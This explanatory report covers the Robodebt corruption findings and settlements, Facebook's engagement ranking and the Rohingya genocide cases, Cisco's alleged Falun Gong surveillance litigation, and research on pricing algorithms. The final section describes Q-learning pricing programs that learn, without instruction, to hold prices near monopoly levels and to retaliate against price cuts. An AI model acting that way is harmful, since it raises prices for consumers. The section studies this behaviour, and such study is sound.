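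In a sealed chapter, the royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal watchdog. The watchdog at first decided not to act. After complaints, its inspector reviewed that decision and found that the watchdog's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent former judge then reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation, which heard witnesses in private on 35 days in 2025.

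The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on 11 March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either for prosecution. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions obtained under the Commission's hearing powers would not be admissible there.

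The watchdog cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. This did not mean that they had done their jobs well, as the findings against Campbell under the code of conduct show. Morrison had failed to realise that his officials' advice was misleading, which the investigators blamed on shortcomings in the departments, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled Cabinet. So the minister could rely on his department, part of which had been deceiving another part, and responsibility ended with two officials, neither of whom will face prosecution.

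What officials knew did affect compensation. The class action first settled in 2021, and the following year recipients shared about A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the royal commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations. Under the new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, the government will pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original sum. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average is A$3,800 each, though amounts may differ between claims. Legal and administrative costs bring the government's new bill to up to A$548.5 million. Garbutt-Young estimates that Robodebt, which was supposed to save money, has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

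The law firm Gordon Legal, which ran the class action, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who asked for an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the first pilots.

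## Facebook's ranking system and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

In Myanmar, the army had the hostile purpose and a foreign company ran the software, whereas in the welfare cases the state both made the harmful rule and ran the software that applied it. The army spread hatred of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country, before and while it drove them out. Much of its propaganda appeared on Facebook, where a program tuned to hold people's attention determined who saw it.

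On 25 August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police and military posts, the army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State. Soldiers killed civilians, raped women and girls, and burned villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide. Solomon (2026) reports in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* that the judges split nine to six and that the court had never before found a state responsible for genocide. Facebook's owner, Meta, was not a party because the ICJ hears only disputes between states.

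### How engagement ranking works

Someone who opens Facebook may have hundreds of new posts waiting and will read only a few of them. The ranking program decides which come first. For each post, it uses past behaviour to estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

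score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

Suppose a company gives a like 1 point, a comment 5 and a share 10. Two posts come from the same town. One announces that the market will reopen on Monday, and the other falsely claims that the town's Muslims are storing weapons.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
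|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market notice | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Weapons rumour | 6% | 4% | 3% | 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.56 |

The program ranks the rumour first, although fewer people would like it and nobody at the company has read it. If only likes counted, the market notice would rank first, with a score of 0.10 against the rumour's 0.06. The company's choice of weights therefore affects which post people see first, even when the company has no view about either. This simple program also treats every comment alike, so a neighbour who comments that the rumour is a lie helps to spread it.

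A post's position then affects how many people see and share it. Suppose 10,000 people could see the rumour, and 80 per cent look at the top post but only 20 per cent scroll down to where the rumour would otherwise have been. Putting it first raises its views from 2,000 to 8,000. If 3 per cent of viewers share it, shares rise from 60 to 240, and each share puts the rumour into more feeds.

Ranking can also change what people write. When Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States, the judges illustrated the refugees' theory with the example of a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a conspiracy story about the Rohingya. The story gets more reactions, so the program shows it to more people, and the user learns to post more conspiracy stories and fewer recipes.

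All the numbers above are invented, and Facebook's real formula has many more terms. Leaked documents later made one set of real weights well known, but Facebook adopted those weights in 2018, so they could not have contributed to the violence of August 2017. The refugees' complaint concerns an earlier system, which they say had favoured engaging posts since 2009.

### The army's campaign

In 2018, five people told reporters that hundreds of Myanmar military personnel had created troll accounts and fake news and celebrity pages on Facebook to spread propaganda. The personnel worked in shifts from bases near the capital and timed their posts for peak viewership, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic, highly secretive Facebook campaign*.

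The United Nations' Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for prosecutions, later documented part of the network in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), an analysis of 43 pages. Most of the pages had no visible connection to the army, and some were about celebrities or popular culture. They carried 10,485 items of hate speech between July and December 2017, according to *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (The Jakarta Post, 2024). Dawn reported that the pages often shared administrators, posted identical material within minutes of each other, and regularly posted from IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) used by the military. The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers.

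The ICJ treated the army's hate campaign as circumstantial evidence that Myanmar intended genocide. It said the hate speech, together with a history of discriminatory laws, had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But it rejected, by fourteen votes to one, a separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. Solomon reports that the court was not satisfied that those who posted had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya, or that the posts directly called for genocide. A program that only counted reactions could hardly meet this standard when the army's own campaign did not.

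The campaign also makes it harder to blame the ranking program, because millions of people followed the army's pages, and a feed that showed the newest posts first would still have delivered hate speech to many of them. Coordinated posting may have worked better under engagement ranking, since a burst of early comments can raise a post's score. The published evidence does not show whether the officers had this in mind.

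### What investigators found about Facebook

For most users in Myanmar, Facebook was effectively the internet. The UN Human Rights Council appointed a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in 2017. The mission found more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya, and called them a small sample. Its 2018 report described the role of social media as "significant" and Facebook as a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018).

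That March, the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had told journalists that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). The mission was more cautious in its written report, where it asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. This suggests that the mission did not think it had settled the matter.

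Facebook then paid for an assessment by BSR, an organisation that advises companies on social responsibility. BSR worked on its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control. It consulted people in Myanmar and interviewed Facebook staff. It concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR's summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), attributes the danger to a minority of users in a country where most people were still learning to judge what they read online.

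Facebook accepted the criticism, and Warofka (2018) wrote in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* that "we agree that we can and should do more." News outlets reported this as an admission of fault, but a critic in Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report "anodyne" and thought its findings differed from that account.

Facebook (2018) reported that in the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar, 63 per cent of which it had found before any user complained. In the last quarter of 2017 the share was only 13 per cent, so the company then depended mostly on users to report hate speech. The American plaintiffs say that the reporting tool was in English, although people could post in Burmese.

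Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further than the UN mission or BSR, concluding that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified" content that incited violence against the Rohingya and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered. It drew on survivors' accounts and on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked. According to PBS News in *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Meta had long presented itself instead as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused and that had failed to moderate their posts adequately.

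Meta itself admits something close to negligence. Amnesty also found that the company had ignored repeated warnings, which would suggest recklessness if its decision-makers understood them. One obvious warning came in July 2014, when a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two men died. None of this suggests that anyone at the company wanted to harm the Rohingya.

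### How much the ranking added

An outsider can document a failure to moderate by counting the reviewers who read Burmese, or by reporting a post and waiting to see whether Facebook removes it. Amplification is harder to prove because it requires comparing the number of people who saw a post with the number who would have seen it in a feed sorted some other way. In the invented example above, ranking multiplied the rumour's views by four, but nobody appears to have published such a figure for Myanmar in 2017.

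The available numbers do not isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking system. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group with 55,000 members who supported Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation. Interactions with the group's posts rose by 200 per cent on 24 and 25 August 2017. The insurgent attacks took place on those days, and people would have reacted more to the posts in any kind of feed, so the increase shows how agitated the group's members were.

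Amnesty found a more direct clue in a leaked document from 2020 about a video featuring Wirathu, a monk notorious for his attacks on Muslims. Over 70 per cent of the video's views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests a video to someone who has just watched another, and these viewers had not searched for Wirathu. This is good evidence that Facebook's recommendations could give such material most of its audience, but it covers only one video, dates from three years after the massacres, and concerns a different feature from the main feed. Some of those viewers might have come across the video anyway.

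During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test the effect of ranking by moving randomly chosen users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change measurably in three months. The result may not carry over to Myanmar, because Americans in 2020 had many other sources of news and no army running hundreds of fake accounts against a minority. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a simpler feed would have removed most of the harm.

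Meta is best placed to narrow the uncertainty. Facebook said in 2018 that it was preserving data from the accounts and pages it had removed. In June 2020 The Gambia asked a US court for such data to use in its genocide case, according to the Taipei Times (2021). If the records are detailed enough, they could show which views came from a page's followers and which came from recommendations. Even then, they could not show what people would have done in 2017 with a different feed.

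Facebook's ranking probably widened the audience for hatred of the Rohingya, since hateful posts attract reactions and the program promoted posts that drew them. It is much less clear whether this led to more deaths. Soldiers carried out most of the killing in an organised operation, and the army could have ordered it without Facebook. The ranking may have had more influence on the civilians who joined in, and on the many others who approved or ignored the violence.

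### The American lawsuit and Section 230

A Rohingya refugee sued Meta in California in 2021, on behalf of herself and others, for at least $150 billion. She had fled Myanmar after the military detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. She sued for negligence and strict product liability, so she did not have to prove that Meta intended any violence. The product liability claim alleged that Facebook was a product with a defective design.

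The obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Someone libelled in a reader's letter can sue the newspaper that printed it, but if the reader posts the same letter on Facebook, the victim can generally sue only the reader. The law allowed websites to host millions of posts without checking each one, but Congress wrote it before anyone had built a feed like Facebook's.

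The trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff had missed a two-year deadline. In April 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal under Section 230 instead. The refugees had argued that they were challenging a product's design, not anyone's speech. Judge Ryan Nelson answered that the harm still came from what users had written, and that under the court's earlier rulings, choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing. He contrasted the case with one about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, a danger that did not depend on anything another user had posted.

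A service loses its protection if it helps create the unlawful content. The Ninth Circuit found that Meta had not done so, partly because the complaint did not plausibly allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts. Under the refugees' theory, however, treating all posts alike was the defect, because a program that promoted whatever drew a reaction would promote hatred wherever hatred was popular.

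All three judges thought their court had stretched Section 230 too far, although its precedents bound them. Judge Marsha Berzon would limit the protection to traditional decisions such as whether to publish, alter or withdraw a post, and would exclude recommendations. She agreed with another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, which in 2024 had allowed a mother to sue TikTok. TikTok's algorithm had recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and therefore not information from someone else.

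The refugees asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear their case, and in June 2026 Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Even if the refugees won on Section 230, they might not get a trial, because they would also have to overcome the missed deadline. The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the panel for raising Section 230 when it could have ruled on the deadline alone (Goldman, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*).

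The refugees also lost a claim that might have been simpler, about Facebook's English-only tool for reporting abuse. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 does not necessarily protect a platform from claims about such tools. That ruling might have applied, but the refugees' lawyers barely mentioned the tool on appeal, and the judges held that they had forfeited the point.

### The Kenyan case over Ethiopia

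Section 230 does not bind courts outside the United States. In December 2022, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, sued Meta in the High Court in Nairobi, where a contractor moderated Facebook posts from the region. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, is the son of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. During the war in northern Ethiopia, Facebook posts identified the professor, made false accusations against him and revealed where to find him. Gunmen shot and killed him outside his home in November 2021. Abrham says that he had reported the posts and that Facebook acted only after the murder.

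The petitioners want Meta to stop its ranking program from promoting incitement, hire more moderators, and pay about $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, without deciding whether Meta was liable. The petitioners can point to specific posts about one man. That could make amplification easier to investigate than in Myanmar, if the court obtains Meta's records of who saw those posts before the murder and how the posts reached them.

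## Cisco and the surveillance of Falun Gong: a supplier whose customer persecutes

In 2011 a group of Falun Gong practitioners accused Cisco Systems, an American network equipment maker, of designing technology to help the Chinese authorities find members of their religion, knowing that the police would torture many of the people they found. The authorities were open about wanting to stamp out Falun Gong, so the dispute is about the company that allegedly supplied the tools. The case spent fifteen years in American courts without a trial. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), a Supreme Court majority ended it on grounds unrelated to whether the accusations were true.

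### What the plaintiffs alleged and what Cisco replied

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that began in China in the early 1990s and soon had tens of millions of followers. In 1999 the state declared its organisations illegal. The Communist Party began a campaign to make followers renounce their beliefs, and set up a body called Office 610 to run it.

In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc*, Judge Berzon (2023) set out the plaintiffs' account of Cisco's part in this. When a defendant asks for a case to be dismissed at the start, American judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The account therefore consists of allegations that no court has tested.

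According to the plaintiffs, the Party and the police wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that would track Falun Gong followers online. Chinese firms could not yet build it, so officials turned to Western companies. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, met President Jiang Zemin several times from 1998 to discuss the project. At trade shows in Beijing, Cisco handed out brochures that presented its services as useful for *douzheng* against Falun Gong, a Party term that the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle".

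The police chose Cisco in 2001 to submit a high-level design. The plaintiffs said that its engineers in San Jose, California, then developed a database that national, provincial and city police could search, and a library of "signatures", or patterns of internet use typical of Falun Gong followers. Cisco later added a tool that it marketed as able to identify emails containing Falun Gong pictures. It also trained Office 610 agents and regularly updated the signatures.

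Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen, Charles Lee, brought the case. They said the authorities had identified all of them through the Golden Shield, and that interrogators had used the information it collected. One man said his torturers had confronted him with his private emails and text messages and threatened his brother.

Cisco said there was "no basis" for the allegations and that it does not customise products "in any way that would facilitate censorship or repression", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco's role in Falun Gong crackdown in dispute*. A spokesman added that it sold the same technology in China as elsewhere. Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, had made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee three years before the lawsuit. In *Testimony of Mark Chandler*, Chandler (2008) said that people often called Cisco the "plumbers"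 of the internet because its routers and switches carry so much of the traffic.

By then, however, a Cisco sales document from about 2002 had come to light. The journalist Roy Mark reported in *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity* (2008) that it mentioned the Chinese government's efforts to suppress Falun Gong. The document is good evidence that some of Cisco's sales staff knew what the customer wanted, but weaker evidence that engineers built anything special, since a salesman might repeat a customer's aims to sell standard equipment.

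### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting torture, which means helping others commit it, rather than of torturing people itself. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must have a guilty state of mind, but courts disagree about what counts as one.

Suppose a garage owner sells a can of petrol to a man who says he will use it to burn down his neighbour's house. The owner has nothing against the neighbour and just wants the sale. He will probably escape liability if the law requires a helper to have the purpose of assisting the crime, but he is liable if knowledge is enough. Companies that supply repressive governments are usually in the same position. They want the contract and may not care what happens to the victims, so a strict purpose test would excuse most of them.

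Two federal appeals courts, the Second and Fourth Circuits, require purpose. They rely on the Rome Statute, which covers anyone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. The Second Circuit applied this standard when it ruled against Black South Africans who had sued IBM for allegedly designing technology that the apartheid government used to produce identity documents and strip people of their citizenship. The court found that they had not adequately alleged that IBM acted with that purpose.

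The Ninth Circuit chose a knowledge standard instead, relying largely on trials held after the Second World War. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy of supplying Zyklon B gas to the SS, knowing the SS would use it to kill people. An American tribunal later acquitted managers at IG Farben of a similar charge because the evidence did not show that they knew how the SS was using the gas. Berzon regarded the wording of the Rome Statute as a political compromise never meant to replace this older rule.

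The knowledge and purpose tests are closer than their names suggest. The Ninth Circuit's knowledge test requires only awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that one's acts will assist a crime, which is closer to recklessness in the Model Penal Code's terms. Some lawyers interpret "purpose" using the Rome Statute's general definition of intent, under which awareness can be enough. On that reading, the garage owner could be liable under either test.

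Berzon thought the plaintiffs would probably satisfy a purpose test too, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its products to the campaign to win contracts. This stretches the meaning of "purpose" somewhat, because a firm can tailor a product to a customer's aim without caring whether the customer achieves it. However, a supplier that hopes for further contracts has a stake in the system working.

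The choice matters especially for persecution, which requires an intention to discriminate. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who aids persecution must know of the persecutor's discriminatory intent but need not share it. A supplier with no feelings about a minority could therefore be guilty of aiding its persecution, though not of committing the persecution himself.

### A router and a list of signatures

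Cisco argued that the police could have used its technology lawfully. This is a version of the common view that tools are neutral and only their users do right or wrong. The view is much more plausible for some of the technology in this case than for the rest.

A router reads the address on each packet of data and sends it toward its destination. It works the same way for a hospital as for a police force, and it also carries the emails of the people the police are looking for. If a police force tortures prisoners, the company that sold it a router has contributed about as much to the torture as the company that supplies its electricity.

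Signature matching is more selective. The program compares traffic with a library of patterns and raises an alert when it finds a match. To catch computer viruses, security firms use fragments of the viruses' code as the patterns. If someone replaces those fragments with pictures that Falun Gong followers often send each other, the same program will find the followers.

The program can save a great deal of labour. Suppose the people of a city send 10 million emails a day and an officer can read 500. Reading them all would take 20,000 officers. If the program flags one email in 20,000, one officer can read everything it flags.

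The matching program is a general-purpose tool, but a library of Falun Gong patterns has almost no use except to find Falun Gong followers. Anyone who compiles one for a police force that locks up those followers can hardly claim not to know what it is for. The plaintiffs said that Cisco had supplied and updated the patterns. If the police had added them instead, Cisco could truthfully have said that it sold China the same product it sold everyone else. Internal records and testimony from engineers might have shown who supplied the patterns.

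A seller who knows enough about how a buyer will use a product can be liable even if the product is general-purpose. Zyklon B was a delousing agent, and selling it was ordinarily legal. The Zyklon B and IG Farben cases involved the same gas, but the verdicts differed because of what prosecutors could prove about the sellers' knowledge. Berzon also cited the war crimes conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied rebels in Sierra Leone with satellite phones as well as weapons. The judges in Taylor's case called such phones "perfectly innocuous items" that could still assist crimes.

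The design of a purpose-built feature helps to show what its maker knew. Someone suing over a router would instead need to find a warning that the seller ignored or a meeting at which the customer explained his plans. The feature's effect on the crime is also easier to trace than a router's.

According to Mark (2008), in *Internet Companies Ducking China Policy*, Cisco also argued in its defence that if it did not sell the equipment, someone else would. The plaintiffs' own account lends this some support, because they said that officials had approached several Western companies. But each of those companies could have said the same about its rivals, so the argument would excuse them all.

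### From the first dismissal to the Supreme Court

The Chinese plaintiffs sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lee, as an American, could not use it, so he sued Chambers and another executive, Fredy Cheung, under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

Judge Edward Davila dismissed the case in 2014. Bloomberg (2023) reported that he found it plausible that the police had used custom-designed Cisco software to track believers, but was not convinced that an American court could hear claims about abuses in China. He also found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that Cisco knew it would contribute to violations of international law.

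The Ninth Circuit revived most of the case in July 2023. It held that enough of the alleged conduct took place in the United States for the case to proceed, because Cisco's engineers had alledgedly done the design work in California. Judge Morgan Christen agreed about the torture statute but would have dismissed the claims under the 1789 law. She pointed out that a court would have to find that the Chinese state had broken international law before it could find against Cisco, which could damage relations between the United States and China.

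On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit. It held, six to three, that courts may not create new causes of action (legal grounds for suing) for violations of international norms under the Alien Tort Statute. The majority left in place three that the English jurist William Blackstone had listed in the eighteenth century: violating a safe conduct, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Because courts cannot create a claim for the underlying violation, they cannot create one for aiding it either. The Court also held, with only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissenting, that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture, does not cover those who aid and abet torturers.

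The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true. They also did not decide between knowledge and purpose, although the plaintiffs' lawyers had listed that question in their *Brief in Opposition* (Hoffman, Sweetser and colleagues, 2025). They did not hold that international law permits a company to assist torture, and Cisco had not argued that it does.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, which the Constitution empowers to "define and punish" offences against the law of nations. Such suits also affect foreign policy, even when the defendant is American, because judges must examine what foreign officials did. The court had said in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that judges might occasionally create new claims of this kind, but Barrett noted that the Supreme Court itself had never done so.

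Sotomayor answered that the majority was overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. In her view, the Congress of 1789 expected judges to apply the law of nations without waiting for further legislation, and judges could weigh the diplomatic risks case by case. She considered the risks small in this case because Congress and the State Department had repeatedly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit.

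She has the stronger argument about this particular lawsuit, though the American government's position complicates it. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit took the government's silence as a sign that it was not worried. By 2026 the government's lawyer was arguing on Cisco's side, as Oyez's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* records. But the government's foreign policy argument was a general one against aiding-and-abetting claims, so it did not show that this case would do any diplomatic harm.

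The ruling affects far more than surveillance cases. Nearly all claims against companies under the Alien Tort Statute have been for aiding and abetting, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). Within weeks, the military contractor CACI (2026) cited the ruling when it asked another appeals court to throw out a judgment against it over the torture of detainees in Iraq.

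### Routes that remain

Governments can stop some sales before they happen. When the plaintiffs sued, American export rules required a licence to send China police batons, helmets and shields, but not networking equipment. Cisco argued that it was entitled to rely on this omission. Berzon replied that Congress had not given companies permission to assist crimes by leaving such exports unregulated. The United States has since restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance firms over the repression of the Uyghurs. A 2021 European Union regulation goes further towards distinguishing routers from signature libraries, with special rules for items "specially designed" for covert surveillance. An exporter who is aware that such an item is intended for internal repression must notify the authorities.

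Congress could also create the missing right to sue, as the plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Hoffman, has urged (Courthouse News' *Justices slam court doors on foreign torture claims*). It did something similar for terrorism in 2016, when it allowed victims of certain attacks to sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance. Adding the words "aids and abets" to the torture statute would allow suits against executives such as Chambers but not against Cisco, because that law applies only to human beings.

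Wang (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options* that victims can still sue under other federal laws or state law. Time limits could be a serious obstacle for the Falun Gong plaintiffs, because their complaint is fifteen years old and concerns even earlier events.

David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, supported the plaintiffs in the Supreme Court. In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), he also sees openings in foreign courts. French law is among the more promising for victims. In 2021 French judges placed executives of the firm Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture, over surveillance technology sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. The same year France's highest court ruled on payments that the cement company Lafarge had allegedly made to armed groups in Syria,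 including Islamic State. It held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knows that its help will facilitate them, even if it only wants to keep its business running.

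## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Cisco's liability depended partly on what it knew about the Chinese police's plans, but a shop that lets a program set its prices may have no dealings with anyone who means harm. The owner and his competitors, who also use pricing programs, simply want a good profit. Yet economists have found in simulations that such programs can come to charge far more than competition would normally allow, even though nobody tells them to and the firms never communicate.

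### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Both sell at €1.90 a litre, and either would still make money at €1.60. If one cuts its price by 5 cents, it takes many of the other's customers for a day. The other station then cuts its price too, and soon each sells about as much as before at a lower price. An owner who foresees this may leave her price alone, and if both owners do the same, petrol stays expensive even though they never communicated.

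Economists call this tacit collusion. It works only if each seller expects rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price. Prices can also be high because sellers haven't noticed that a cut would raise their profits, but most economists would call that a mistake. A seller may soon correct such a mistake, while tacit collusion can last.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could learn to collude tacitly by itself. The study simulated two firms with similar products, each using a Q-learning program to set its price. Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and increasingly repeats those that have brought higher rewards. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices. It had both firms' prices from the previous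 period, but no information about the customers and no way to send messages.

The program keeps a table of estimates. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from in each case, so the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging a certain price after a certain pair of prices. After each period the program corrects one cell:

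new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- s is the situation, meaning the two prices from the previous period.
- a is the price that the program has just charged.
- Q(s, a) is the estimate in the cell for that situation and price.
- α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far one new experience changes the estimate.
- π is the profit the firm has just made.
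- δ is the discount factor, which sets how much a euro of profit in the next period counts compared with a euro now.
- s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any price a′ that the program could charge in it.

Suppose the old estimate is 600, the profit is 32, and the best estimate for the new situation is 640. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 640) = 510 + 96 = 606. The last term, δ times the best estimate for the new situation, makes collusion possible. If undercutting brings a good profit today but leads to a situation in which profits have been poor, that term is small, and the estimate for undercutting falls.

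The program normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random, because it can't learn about prices it never tries. In the main experiment it chose randomly about 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2 per cent of the time after a million.

The researchers judged the results against two calculated benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could increase its profit in the current period by changing its own price. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both firms would choose. The table applies the experiment's demand formula to a product that costs €1 to make and has 100 potential customers per period. The middle row shows one of the prices the programs often settled on.

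| | Price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | €1.47 | 47 | €22.29 |
| Both programs at €1.78 | €1.78 | 41 | €32.30 |
| Monopoly | €1.92 | 36 | €33.75 |

The profit-gain index, written Δ, measures how far the firms have moved from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (achieved profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For the middle row, Δ = (32.30 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 10.01 ÷ 11.46, or about 0.87, so the firms get about 87 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

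The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, and nearly all settled into a stable pattern. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across the settings, and 85 per cent in the main experiment. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Even so, experiments with human sellers have often found little or no tacit collusion in groups of that size.

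### What happens when one seller undercuts

High prices alone do not show that the programs were colluding, so Calvano and colleagues also looked for retaliation. After prices settled, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one period, then let both go back to setting prices as they had learned to.

If two programs have settled at €1.78, one firm can raise its profit for the period from €32.30 to about €35.50 by cutting its price to €1.61. In the next period, however, the other program lowered its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly €1.54. If both firms charge that, each earns only €25, so the firm that cut first has already lost more than twice what it gained. Prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. Across the main experiment, retaliation made a forced price cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

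Economists call this response punishment, but it involves no anger. Both tables had come to contain high estimates for keeping the price up after a period of high prices, and low estimates for keeping it up after a price cut.

Two further tests support this interpretation, because the same software priced almost competitively when collusion could not work. When the researchers made the programs give less weight to future profits, by lowering δ to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from the spacing of the 15 available prices. The gain was also modest when the programs had no memory of earlier prices and so could not retaliate.

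### Whether it could happen in a real market

The programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour was stable, which would take about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Few firms would let a program experiment on their customers for that long.

Calvano and colleagues answered that prices begin to rise well before the programs have finished learning, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each pair had found its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

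Faster methods have since weakened the objection about time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more advanced kind of reinforcement learning could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace.

Another objection is that the high prices reflect poor exploration. A program that has rarely tried undercutting in the right circumstances may not have learned that it is profitable. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which collusion disappears when Q-learning programs explore enough, and reports that the result depends on details of the method. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes earlier found that prices were much lower when a program also calculated what it would have earned at the prices it did not charge.

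Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion. The retaliation against forced price cuts is good evidence for their view, since a program that had merely overlooked undercutting would not be expected to retaliate.

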